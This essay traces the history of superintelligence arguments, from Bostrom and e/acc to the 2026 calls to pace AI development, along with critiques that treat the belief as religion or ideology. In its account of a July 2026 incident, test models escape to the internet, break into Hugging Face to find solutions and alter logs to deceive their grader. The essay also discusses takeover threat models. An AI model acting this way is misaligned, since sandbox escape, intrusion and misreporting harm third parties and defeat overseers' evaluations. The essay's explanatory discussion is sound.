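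In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom avoided the word "singularity" because people used it in so many confused senses and because of its "techno-utopian connotations". A reader could now worry about superintelligent machines without believing that the singularity would come in 2045 or hoping for immortality.

### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

*Superintelligence* collected nearly fifty years of scattered arguments in one book from a university press. Before it was published, MIRI's circle discussed a nearly finished draft in a reading group that Muehlhauser organised in 2013. The table shows where some of the book's main ideas had appeared earlier. "Documented" means that Bostrom credits the earlier writer, and "inferred" means that the ideas are similar and he probably knew the earlier version.

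| Idea in *Superintelligence* | Earlier version | Link |
|---|---|---|
| An intelligence explosion | Good, 1965 | Documented |
| Minds that are faster, and minds that are better | Vinge's weak and strong superhumanity, 1993 | Documented |
| A sudden jump in economic growth | Hanson's growth modes, 2000 | Documented |
| Most goals give a machine reasons to seek resources | Omohundro's drives, 2008 | Documented |
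| Giving a machine the goals people would choose if they knew more | Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition", 2004 | Documented |
| One project gains enough of a lead to control the future | Drexler's leading force, 1986 | Inferred |
| A machine behaves well until it is strong enough not to | Yudkowsky's reply to Hibbard, 2003 | Inferred |

Bostrom improved on many of these ideas. For example, he expressed the speed of a takeoff as the effort and skill that go into improving a machine, divided by the difficulty of improving it. Progress speeds up if the machine can add its own effort faster than the work gets harder. The formula shows that Hanson and Yudkowsky needed to estimate both quantities, though it does not settle their dispute.

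He left out most of the transhumanists' excitement and relied on surveys of experts instead of extrapolating trends to predict a date. He also wrote little about neural networks, which had begun to outperform other methods in 2012. The typical machine in the book has an explicit goal that its programmers must specify correctly. Developers instead trained systems on huge amounts of human writing, which gave the systems broad knowledge of what people value but left uncertain which goals the systems would pursue. The book's general warnings still apply to such systems, though some of its detailed proposals fit them poorly.

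In his book, Bostrom mostly treats the companies that might build a superintelligence as abstract "projects", so he says less than Hibbard did about who would own it. He did propose that people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity.

### Puerto Rico and OpenAI

Bostrom's book quickly reached wealthy readers. In August 2014 Musk recommended it on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In early 2015 Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. He also recommended the book and thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Muehlhauser for reading his drafts.

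In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, which the physicist Max Tegmark had founded with Tallinn and others the year before, held a private conference in Puerto Rico. The group photograph shows Vinge, Hanson, Sandberg, Hibbard and Yudkowsky with Musk, all three founders of DeepMind, and Ilya Sutskever, who would soon co-found OpenAI. Selman and several other members of the AAAI panel also attended.

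Thousands of people signed the conference's open letter, which called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. Musk then gave $10 million for grants. The letter was much milder than anything Yudkowsky or Bostrom had written and did not mention extinction, which helps explain why so many AI researchers signed it. Their signatures show that they thought safety research was worthwhile, not that they expected an intelligence explosion.

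By then Musk no longer trusted Google, which had bought DeepMind in January 2014 after agreeing to keep the company's technology out of military use and set up an independent board to oversee any AGI. Metz and colleagues report that Musk argued with Google's co-founder Larry Page at Musk's birthday party in 2015. The two were repeating Moravec's old argument. By their account, Page expected people to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete until the best one won. Musk said that the machines would destroy humanity, and Page called him a "specieist" for favouring humans over digital life.

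A few weeks later Musk had dinner with Altman and several researchers, and OpenAI grew out of that meeting. Altman had already made the case for it in a May 2015 email to Musk, which became public years later in a lawsuit. He wrote that people almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first".

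OpenAI's public announcement that December was less blunt. The founders said they wanted to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, without needing to make a profit. Since human-level AI might do great good or great damage, they thought it important for a leading laboratory to put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests.

Altman's email combines Vinge's claim that nobody can stop the technology with Legg's view that a responsible group should therefore try to be first. Altman may have reached both conclusions on his own, since they are simple enough to reach without much reading. But Alton reports in *The end is nigh* that Altman called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Yudkowsky considered its founding a disaster.

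## What do today's accelerationists and advocates of a slowdown owe to the early writers?

Most of the arguments that accelerationists and advocates of a slowdown make today are at least twenty years old. Some people inherited theirs, either naming an earlier writer or having taken part in the earlier debate themselves. Others seem to have reached an old argument independently. The new arguments mostly draw on an industry that builds capable AI systems and uses them to build better ones, which nobody could study in 2005.

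### Runaway capitalism

In 1994, a year after Vinge's NASA essay, Nick Land, a philosopher at the University of Warwick, gave a talk called "Meltdown". Kritik Bakis' *Silicon Valley's Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* describes him twitching under an oversized black jumper and sometimes whispering. He began by saying that a "technocapital singularity" had captured the Earth.

Vinge's singularity would start when somebody created a superhuman mind, but Land traced his back to the Renaissance. As Epoch Magazine explains, he saw the economy and technology as a single process in which each speeds up the other. Profits pay for better machines, which bring more profit. He saw the merchants, laws and governments of ordinary history books as only surface effects of this process. According to e-flux, he regarded politics and morality as blockages, and people as something the process could eventually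 discard as "mere drag".

Moravec also expected machines to replace humanity, but he thought of them as humanity's children and wanted them to pay for its retirement. Land offered no such reassurance when he wrote in 1994, "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future" (quoted in D'Ancona's *Nick Land, the dark magus of AI*). That prediction looks doubtful after 32 years.

It is unclear whether Land had read Vinge, since he also drew on French philosophy and science fiction. His own contribution was to treat the market as the runaway intelligence, so nobody had to invent an AI to set it off. This made his claim harder to test than Good's, which requires a machine that designs better machines, because almost any growth in trade or technology would fit it.

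### The "will of the universe"

"Effective accelerationism" (e/acc) began on Twitter. The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* quotes the May 2022 message in which a user calling himself Beff Jezos introduced it. The podcast Bankless identifies him as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded an AI company called Extropic. In diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023), a transcript of an online discussion, Verdon recalls having a "transhumanist bent" and bonding with friends over their dislike of the AI safety movement.

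Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, set out the theory, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Physics favours arrangements of matter that capture more energy and turn it into entropy.
2. Life is good at this, and intelligent life is better.
3. Companies and states are larger organisms made of many minds. Capitalism moves resources to the most useful ones, so it is a form of intelligence too.
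4. The whole system is too complicated for anyone to control from the top.
5. People should therefore let it adapt freely and help it to speed up, towards a "technocapital singularity".

The phrase in the last step is Land's, and the notes credit him with the idea in the third step, so this part of the theory is clearly inherited. The physics is new to the debate, but it does not support the conclusion, because physics may favour an outcome that people have good reason to resist. A commenter on the notes imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the universe wants her nutrients back. If physics favours the outcome as strongly as Jezos and bayeslord believe, it is also hard to see why their help is needed. Moravec had the same difficulty when he compared himself to a mosquito pushing a boulder.

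The accelerationists' case against regulation relies on a theorem by the biologist Ronald Fisher, that a population's average fitness rises faster when its members differ more in fitness. They argue that regulation slows progress by making companies more alike. This argument works when failures are small. Suppose 100 companies each try a different design for a powerful AI, and each design has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone. The market would have many designs to choose from, but the chance that anyone survived would be 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 per cent.

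Jezos and bayeslord also dismiss the fear that unconscious machines might take over, because they think such "zombie" minds would lose out to conscious ones. Bostrom had described that danger in 2002, writing that competition might favour machines that spend everything on growth and have no inner life. The accelerationists' dismissal depends on consciousness making a machine more competitive, which nobody knows to be true, while Bostrom needed only to show that the danger was possible.

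"Notes on e/acc principles and tenets" says that e/acc differs from transhumanism in having no allegiance to biology. That is unfair to people like Moravec, who were discussing uploading in the 1980s. The larger difference is in who benefits. Extropians hoped that their own minds would escape their bodies, whereas e/acc's founders want intelligence in general to survive. The Extropians also named themselves after the opposite of entropy, while e/acc's founders want the universe to produce entropy faster.

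Some old Extropians joined the movement anyway. Giulio Prisco, the transhumanist who found de Garis too gloomy, writes in Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* that the movement is about everything "we used to discuss in the extropian mailing lists". His essay shows that at least one Extropian moved to e/acc, but not that Verdon had read the lists.

### Fifty-six saints

The Silicon Valley investor Marc Andreessen brought these ideas to a much larger audience with *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which takes the "techno-capital machine" from Land and the law of accelerating returns from Kurzweil. Andreessen wants people to speed technology up deliberately "to ensure the fulfillment" of Kurzweil's law, although a real law would hold without deliberate effort.

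Andreessen's manifesto ends with a list of 56 "patron saints". It includes von Neumann, Kurzweil, Land, Kevin Kelly, Beff Jezos, bayeslord and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand, but omits Vinge, Good, Moravec, Drexler and Max More. The 2023 transcript has "pmarca", Andreessen's Twitter name, in its title, so he probably knew the accelerationists' ideas at first hand.

Much of Andreessen's manifesto resembles More's earlier writing. Andreessen attacks the precautionary principle and says that preventing an AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder. More made the same case against caution in 2004, in milder language, and in 2000 Yudkowsky counted the people who would die each day while the world waited for a superintelligence. Andreessen may have rediscovered the argument, or the resemblance may come from a common source. He and the Extropians both admired Hayek, who thought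 that planners could never have as much knowledge as a market brings together.

But More at least offered a rule for weighing dangers against benefits. Andreessen lists "existential risk" among the names for a six-decade "demoralization campaign" and does not discuss whether AI could cause a catastrophe. If it could, the lives lost by delaying AI would have to be weighed against the lives a catastrophe could take.

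Land used the idea of a techno-capital machine to argue that nobody was in charge. Andreessen reversed that conclusion, saying that the machine "works for us" and that people will always be the masters of technology.

| | Markets | Human survival | The individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extropians | A source of order without rulers | People should live indefinitely, in new bodies if they like | The purpose of the whole project |
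| Land, 1990s | Part of a process that controls itself | People will not last | Unimportant |
| Jezos and bayeslord, 2022 | A form of intelligence | Intelligence must survive, but need not be human | Part of larger organisms |
| Andreessen, 2023 | The best way to find and spread good ideas | At least 50 billion people, on Earth and other planets | An ambitious builder who masters technology |

### Steering again

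Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in November 2023 with the essay *My techno-optimism*. He agreed that most technology is good and that delaying it does harm, but he thought AI was different because it might replace humans as the most capable minds on the planet. He proposed "d/acc", in which the d could stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential.

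The word "differential" is Bostrom's, and Buterin's policy is close to Bostrom's differential technological development. Buterin wanted people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. His historical example was Switzerland, where mountains made it easier for people to resist conquerors and govern themselves.

Buterin added that the defences should not depend on a powerful authority. Bostrom had relied on responsible governments, and Drexler on a leading force with active shields, but Buterin wanted tools that ordinary people and small communities could run themselves. This appeals to anyone who shares the Extropians' distrust of the state. Such tools are much less useful against a superintelligence, which an air filter or a secure phone would not stop.

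Buterin seems to have accepted this. In January 2025 he suggested that if milder measures failed, governments should be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two, to give people time to prepare.

### Stop

Yudkowsky went further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 and written with Nate Soares, who runs the institute Yudkowsky helped to found. They argue that developers grow modern AI systems instead of designing them. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the system behaves well, but it does not reveal what goals the system has acquired. Those goals can differ from what was rewarded, just as evolution rewarded people for eating energy-rich food and they went on to invent sweeteners with no energy in them. If a superintelligence's goals differed as much from what its makers had rewarded, it would have no reason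 to keep people alive, and nobody would get a second try.

The book takes its reasoning mostly from Yudkowsky's own dispute with Hibbard and from Omohundro's work on machines that seek resources. It is new in matching that reasoning to how companies actually build AI. Developers now sell machines whose goals they cannot read, which Yudkowsky had to imagine in the early debates.

An accident in July 2026 gave the argument some support. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that two models OpenAI was testing on hacking problems exploited an unknown software flaw to reach the internet. They inferred that the company Hugging Face might store the solutions and broke into its systems to look for them. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* adds that they altered records of their activities to deceive the automated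 grader. The models pursued a good score in a way their makers had not intended, the kind of failure Yudkowsky predicted. But OpenAI had made them less likely than usual to refuse harmful requests, and the incident does not show that a more capable model would inevitably kill everyone.

Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban. Countries would monitor any collection of more than eight of the most advanced AI chips, prohibit research that makes AI more powerful, and if necessary destroy a data centre that broke the rules. In 2000, Yudkowsky argued that restrictions would only drive the work to rogue states. Joy wanted inspections at the time, but could not say how an inspector would recognise dangerous research. Inspectors could now track chips, which partly solves that problem as long as AI depends on scarce ones.

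In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more modest proposal, the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

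The first condition puts the burden of proof on the builders, as the precautionary principle did in the 1990s. More had tried to remove that burden. The second condition has little precedent among the early writers, who argued about what governments, inventors or machines would do and rarely asked whether the public should be able to say no.

### Slow down

By 2026 some of the people building AI wanted a way to go more slowly. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a short statement, appeared in July with the signatures of 1,171 employees of leading AI companies, including Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief scientist. The signers said that companies might soon automate AI research and that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for setting a deliberate pace.

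Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories were asking for a way to slow AI development, not for a slowdown yet. That helped people with different views to sign. According to The Decoder, one Google employee thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred having a plan to reacting in panic during a crisis.

Like Vinge, the signatories say that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. But he assumed that an agreement could not be enforced, while they treat enforcement as a practical problem that people could work on. One of them, Leo Gao of OpenAI, compares the danger to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, as Yudkowsky did in 2008, and uses Good's term for it, "intelligence explosion".

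That September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing down while continuing to build. He thought the pause some people demanded in 2023 made little sense, because AI was then too weak for researchers to learn much from it about the dangers of stronger systems. It would have been like studying human psychology by "performing experiments on bacteria". Shane Legg had similarly doubted in 2008 that anyone could do useful safety work without a concrete design. But researchers who wait for a dangerous machine to study have less time to study it. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident might be able to take over the entire internet.

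Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed five principles for a law. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, companies would assess the risks of their models, submit to independent tests, give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and have to reach safety thresholds before going further. They would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

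The waiting period is the most original proposal here, and it addresses Yudkowsky's 1996 calculation, in which each round took half as long as the one before. If every new model had to wait 90 days before it could help with the next, the number of rounds would be limited to about four a year, however clever the models became. Each round might still bring a large improvement, but the rounds could not shrink to days or hours. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei compares the wait to a control rod in a reactor, and that Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, except for safety work.

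Amodei's larger plan resembles Drexler's, in which the democracies would keep a lead and use it to proceed cautiously. Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Six weeks is 12 to 23 per cent of such a lead, so a country could make only a few such delays before losing its lead, unless its rival slowed down too.

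Many people thought Amodei had asked for too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, and has a bill with Senator Bernie Sanders to do so. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects to Amodei's "race to the top", in which Anthropic builds leading models so that its safety practices will influence competitors. Amodei says this does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. Mowshowitz answers that it draws everyone into a faster race to superintelligence as well as a race to be safe, an objection that also applied to Legg's case for being first.

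### The charge of capture

David Sacks, an investor who advises President Trump on technology, instead accuses Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which a company shapes its industry's rules to suit itself. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026) quotes his argument that safety rules impose fixed costs that large companies can absorb but small ones cannot. For example, an audit that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of the income of a company that earns $10 billion, but all the income of one that earns $10 million.

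The arithmetic is sound, but it matters only if the rules apply to small companies. Amodei's proposals target developers of frontier models, so the effect on small companies depends largely on where a law sets the threshold for coverage and whether that threshold later changes.

When Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman called for slower progress in September, Sacks told them to "go ahead". He wrote that their two companies were the frontier, needed nobody's permission to slow down, and already had commercial reasons to make their models more reliable. Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026) quotes his post at length. His challenge is a fair test of sincerity, and Anthropic has partly passed it by delaying its next model and holding back new releases. But a company that slows down alone cannot be sure that the others will do the same, which is why the employees asked for a joint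 arrangement.

Sacks also doubts that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative traces one connection to Holden Karnofsky, once the Singularity Institute's most thorough critic. He co-founded a grant-maker that has helped fund the evaluation group METR, and he now works at Anthropic, where his wife is president. These ties are a good reason to use several evaluators and publish their findings, but they do not show that METR's findings are wrong.

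The charge of capture is new because there was hardly an AI industry in 2005. Hibbard came closest to it in 2003, when he warned that rich organisations would define "good" to suit themselves, but he concluded that governments should regulate them. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) draws on years of covering companies to judge that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". The documents support this, since they show that Amodei was discussing the dangers of AI with Yudkowsky in 2013, eight years before he had a company to protect. Sincere people can still propose rules that happen to help them, so examining the rules makes more sense than examining the motives.

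### Someone else will build it

Everyone in this debate has to deal with Vinge's claim that if one group holds back, another will go ahead. Accelerationists use it as a reason to hurry. Andreessen writes that democracies with weak technology lose to "their autocratic rivals". Amodei uses it to argue against a pause, because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. The employees use it to argue for coordination. Yudkowsky and Soares reject the idea that being first would help, because they think whoever builds a superintelligence will die with everyone else.

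Governments also argue that a slowdown would let a rival win. Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026) reports that in August Sacks opposed federal testing of new models, saying "China's gonna win if we do this". Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", while the Chinese side called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook" and a Chinese newspaper saw it as a plan to preserve American dominance. A country that is behind has reason to suspect any agreement that would keep it behind. The reasoning has hardly changed since 1991, when Drexler's chapter-writers imagined Japan in the lead.

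An example with invented values shows why the claim is so persuasive. Suppose a government values winning at +100, losing to its rival at −100, and a machine escaping everyone's control at −1,000. The machine has a 20 per cent chance of escaping no matter who builds it.

- **The rival builds it alone.** The expected value is 0.8 × (−100) + 0.2 × (−1,000), or −280.
- **Both race with equal chances.** Winning and losing cancel out, which leaves 0.2 × (−1,000), or −200.
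- **Neither builds it.** The value is 0.

Racing is the better choice if the rival will go ahead regardless, even though the machine is very dangerous, but stopping together is better still if the rival would stop as part of a deal. Two governments that fully agree about the danger can therefore choose differently because they expect different things of each other. Haste may also make an escape more likely, and in this example it is better to let the rival build alone once racing raises the risk above 28 per cent.

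### Super Intelligence, by order

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" in official communications. MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'* quotes him as explaining that "it's not artificial. It's very powerful". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* says the change was meant to improve the public's increasingly negative view of the technology. The order praises AI for amplifying human ingenuity, which Vinge would have called intelligence amplification.

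For now, the executive order's term "super intelligence" covers everything the law already defined as AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* says the law defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people have set. That includes spam filters, whereas a superintelligence in the older sense had to far exceed the best human minds.

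Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the order changes no statute. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, but only Congress could adopt one. In the meantime, the two meanings can easily be confused. When the signatories of the 2025 statement call for a ban on superintelligence, they mean machines that can outperform people at essentially every mental task. Under the government's definition, the ban would also cover film recommendations.

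## Is belief in a coming superintelligence a religion or an ideology in disguise?

Accelerationists and people who want a ban disagree about what to do, but both expect superintelligence to be possible and enormously important. Some critics think this shared belief is the real problem. They have compared it to religious prophecy, traced it to eugenics, and argued that it depends more on a view of history than on knowledge of machines. Any of these charges could be true, and superintelligence could still arrive.

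### The end of the world, again

The story of the singularity resembles religious stories about the end of the world. History speeds up towards a single event that brings either destruction or eternal life, and if cryonics works, people frozen after death will live again. Mockers call it the "rapture of the nerds", after the belief that God will carry faithful Christians up to heaven in the last days.

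People inside the movement noticed the resemblance to religion early. When Hanson collected comments on Vinge's idea in 1998, Max More wrote that it combined technological excitement with "the essence of Christian apocalyptic and millenarian hopes". He thought its strong appeal was a reason to examine it more critically. Damien Broderick, an Australian writer who called the singularity "the Spike", regretted that the forecast dates fell so close to those of superstitious prophets. He wondered whether the hope was a "cargo-cult delusion" and asked for hard thinking instead of reverence.

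David Brin, a novelist trained as a physicist, saw Vinge's idea as part of a long tradition of "techno-transcendentalism". He wrote that for most of history people had sought a higher state through prayer, good conduct or mental discipline, but in the past century some had sought it through knowledge and skill. His examples included Marxism, Freudian psychology, eugenics, nuclear power and space colonies. Such hopes often came with contempt for existing society. Brin then said he believed in a coming singularity himself, because "the alternative is simply too awful to accept". He feared that weapons of mass destruction would spread to small groups before people became wise enough to live with them. That fear is a reason to hope for a singularity but not evidence that one will happen, so Brin's own belief fit the tradition he had described.

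Anders Sandberg, whom Broderick quoted, worried most about the version of the singularity in which people become something unknowable. Discussions of it tended to end with the claim that nobody can predict what comes afterwards, which he compared to believers saying "It is the Will of God". He also thought this version made people feel helpless, as if the singularity were destiny.

Sandberg's complaint suggests asking whether people protect the belief from evidence, which is a better test than whether it resembles a religion. The early writers differ on this. Vinge listed signs that would show he was wrong, and Yudkowsky gave up the belief that intelligence brings goodness after building his plans on it. Kurzweil is harder to judge. As Fisher and Severini describe, he extended his law of accelerating returns back to the Big Bang, wrote of the growth of order as the "meaning" and "purpose"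 of technological change, and called the singularity "destiny". When a documentary maker asked him whether God exists, he replied, "Not yet." Unlike a forecast about the price of computing, a claim about the purpose of the universe can't be tested by measurement.

The essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn has compared these ideas with those of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist. Teilhard thought evolution was drawing human minds together towards a final union with God, which he called the Omega Point. Fisher and Severini, who cite O'Gieblyn's 2021 book, mention a possible direct historical link. The most likely route is through Julian Huxley, who gave transhumanism its name and wrote the introduction to the English edition of Teilhard's best-known book. This link might explain the shape of Kurzweil's story, but it explains much less about Good's argument, which has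 no cosmic purpose and ends with a warning about control.

Some critics called the singularitarians a cult. In September 2000, after someone joked that they should be called "Eliezerarians", Yudkowsky told him to wash out his mouth with soap. "This is not a cult," he wrote, and added that he had no authority over any other singularitarian. The argument continued in the comments on a blog post, *The Superlative Summary* (2007). One commenter, jimf, defined a cult as a group whose leader nobody may challenge. Another, who called himself Utilitarian, named nine prominent figures, from Kurzweil to Moravec, and pointed out that they regularly criticised one another.

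Utilitarian had the stronger argument, since Hanson, Hibbard and Legg all challenged Yudkowsky at length in public. But jimf also recalled that a regular on the SL4 list had blamed himself for having "almost destroyed the world last Christmas" by trying to write an AI, and that nobody there seemed to find this odd. If jimf remembered it correctly, members had lost their sense of proportion, though that doesn't show that they were following a guru.

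Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, objects that talk of cults and raptures makes the debate look illegitimate, so people dismiss the arguments without examining them. He separates two ideas called "singularity". In the first, artificial minds endanger humanity. In the second, people merge with technology and escape disease and ageing. The comparison with salvation fits the second idea much better. Eden was not neutral, since Sandberg and the transhumanist David Pearce sat on the board of his think tank, but the distinction is sound because a person can fear a badly designed machine without hoping to live for ever.

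### The TESCREAL bundle

Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres made the best-known version of the political charge in a 2024 paper, *The TESCREAL bundle: Eugenics and the promise of utopia through artificial general intelligence*. Gebru is an AI ethics researcher who lost her job at Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Torres is a philosopher who once belonged to one of the movements the 2024 paper attacks.

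TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists want intelligence to spread through the universe. Rationalists here are the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing and LessWrong. Effective altruists try to use evidence and reason to do as much good as possible, and longtermists hold that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. In the Truthdig article *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and treats Extropianism, singularitarianism and cosmism as variations of it.

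Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, on investigative journalism about who funded whom, and on histories of eugenics. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises the case, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Eugenicists, beginning with Francis Galton in the nineteenth century, wanted to improve the human stock by controlling who had children.
2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed the idea of transhumanism.
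3. The other movements grew out of transhumanism or share its members, its donors and its interest in IQ.
4. The attempt to build AGI therefore continues the eugenic project of creating a superior being, and the old prejudices come with it.

Part of the second step is well supported. According to Globaia, Huxley was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, just after he promoted the word "transhumanism". There is also evidence of prejudice. In 1996 Bostrom wrote on the Extropians' email list that black people were less intelligent than white people, and used a racial slur. He apologised in 2023. Gebru and Torres also cite support within these movements for Charles Murray, an American political scientist who argued that genes probably play some part in racial differences in average IQ.

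The route from Huxley to the AI laboratories is less clear. Max More built his movement mainly from libertarian philosophy, cryonics and Drexler's machines. He wanted individuals to alter their own bodies and minds, whereas governments influenced by eugenics had sterilised people against their will. That difference is only a partial defence, because a movement can give up coercion and still rank people by intelligence. But several of the scientists who met at Dartmouth in 1956 wanted to build a machine with human abilities before organised transhumanism existed.

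Gebru and Torres claim that the TESCREAL bundle drives the race to build AGI, though they accept that many people in the race do not hold its views. Their claim was more plausible when DeepMind depended largely on Thiel's money than it is now. Today's AI companies have paying customers, and would probably continue the race even if every transhumanist gave up transhumanism. Torres agrees that profit is part of the motive.

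Gebru and Torres's best argument is that engineers can test a system built for a specific purpose but cannot properly test an undefined one. The argument, from the paper's abstract, doesn't depend on eugenics. Engineers can check a program that reads X-rays against the diagnoses of good doctors. But they have no complete list of things to check in a machine for every possible task, so they can't say what it is safe to use for. Gebru and Torres want researchers to build systems with clear limits instead. Yudkowsky, whom they place in the bundle, also thinks that no set of tests can establish that a superintelligence is safe.

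### Do its members agree?

*The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute DAIR, quotes Torres's judgement that accelerationists and effective altruists have "more or less identical" visions of the future. Ozy Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, agrees that the two groups have a lot in common. Andreessen wants to speed up AI and Yudkowsky wants to stop it, but both assume that human minds are not unique, that the future will soon become very strange, and that intelligence should spread to the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look alike to a medieval peasant because both believe in elections and free speech.

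But Brennan accuses Torres of writing as if anyone who holds one of these beliefs holds them all. An effective altruist may worry about AI but have no interest in transhumanism. Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025) introduces two more critics of the acronym, James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who have written in defence of left-wing futurism. Hughes once ran the World Transhumanist Association and has long argued for a welfare state, so he is a counterexample to any claim that transhumanists share one political outlook.

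The grouping is quite helpful for identifying which assumptions went unchallenged when rich technologists discussed the future, but it is nearly useless for deciding whether to ban superintelligence, because it covers people who want opposite laws.

Brennan also argues that philosophy has less influence on these people's priorities than Torres thinks. Anyone who expects AI to kill everyone within thirty years will put AI first, whether or not they care about the distant future. The philosopher Toby Ord, a longtermist, puts the chance that climate change will cause human extinction at one in a thousand. That amounts to 8 million expected deaths among the 8 billion people alive now. A longtermist would also count the generations that would never be born, and so should worry more about the climate than other people do. If longtermists give climate change less attention than AI, it is because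 they think AI is far more likely to cause extinction.

Brennan then objects to Torres's call to slow or completely halt technological innovation, because disabled people and premature babies depend on technology to stay alive. This is a fair criticism of Torres's political programme, but it doesn't show whether the account of the bundle is accurate.

Brennan responds to the charge of religion by saying that atheists have looked for meaning in improving this world since at least the Humanist Manifesto of 1933, and that there is nothing sinister about it. Gebru and Torres argue more specifically that the promise of paradise and the threat of extinction belong to the same outlook, because the people who warn of the danger still want superintelligence. That describes Sam Altman well, since he founded OpenAI in the same year that he warned about superhuman AI. It no longer describes Yudkowsky's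 position on what people should do now.

### Technology instead of politics

Dale Carrico, who taught rhetoric at Berkeley, had criticised transhumanist politics years earlier without basing his argument on eugenics. His blog's motto was "Using Technology to Deepen Democracy, Using Democracy to Ensure Technology Benefits Us All". He objected to what he called "superlative" talk, which turns real research into promises of immortality, superintelligence and limitless wealth.

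In 2007, Utilitarian listed what he took to be Carrico's main points. One was that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected the politics that would decide who gained from it. Another was that the Extropians had left transhumanism with a libertarian dogmatism. The others were that transhumanists gave too little weight to mainstream scientists' doubts, and too much to existential risk compared with problems people already had.

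Suppose somebody uses nanotechnology to build a machine that makes medicines for almost nothing. If one company owns the patent and charges what it likes, poor patients may be no better off. Farmers already grow enough food for everyone, yet hundreds of millions of people go hungry. Even when an invention makes it possible to produce plenty, who gets it depends on laws and bargaining. *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* makes a similar criticism of the "up wing", people who treat technology as a way out of political and ethical disputes altogether.

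Utilitarian accepted much of this, including the complaint about libertarians. But he thought Carrico was partly objecting to people who did not value democracy for its own sake, which is a disagreement about values rather than about what machines will be able to do. When jimf called the technological forecasts "extremely, extremely dubious", Utilitarian asked for a number so that he could tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

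Carrico's criticism applies more to some of the early writers than to others. Kurzweil had little to say about who would own the machines. Drexler worried a great deal about concentrated power, and Hibbard thought the owners' values were the main danger. The criticism seems to fit Max More best, since he hoped technology would let people live free of the state.

### A theory of history

Fisher and Severini's charge concerns method. They divide people who argue about AI's future into "transformationalists", who expect it to change society profoundly, and "skeptics", who doubt it. Some transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, treat the change as inevitable, while Bostrom treats it as likely. Fisher and Severini argue that the camps differ over three questions, none of which science can settle:

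- Can a machine be intelligent, and could people tell if it was?
- How far back should forecasters look for patterns, and how far ahead can they see?
- Will new ideas remove obstacles to progress faster than new obstacles appear?

On the last question, progress speeds up if ideas win, stays steady if they only keep pace, and stagnates if obstacles win.

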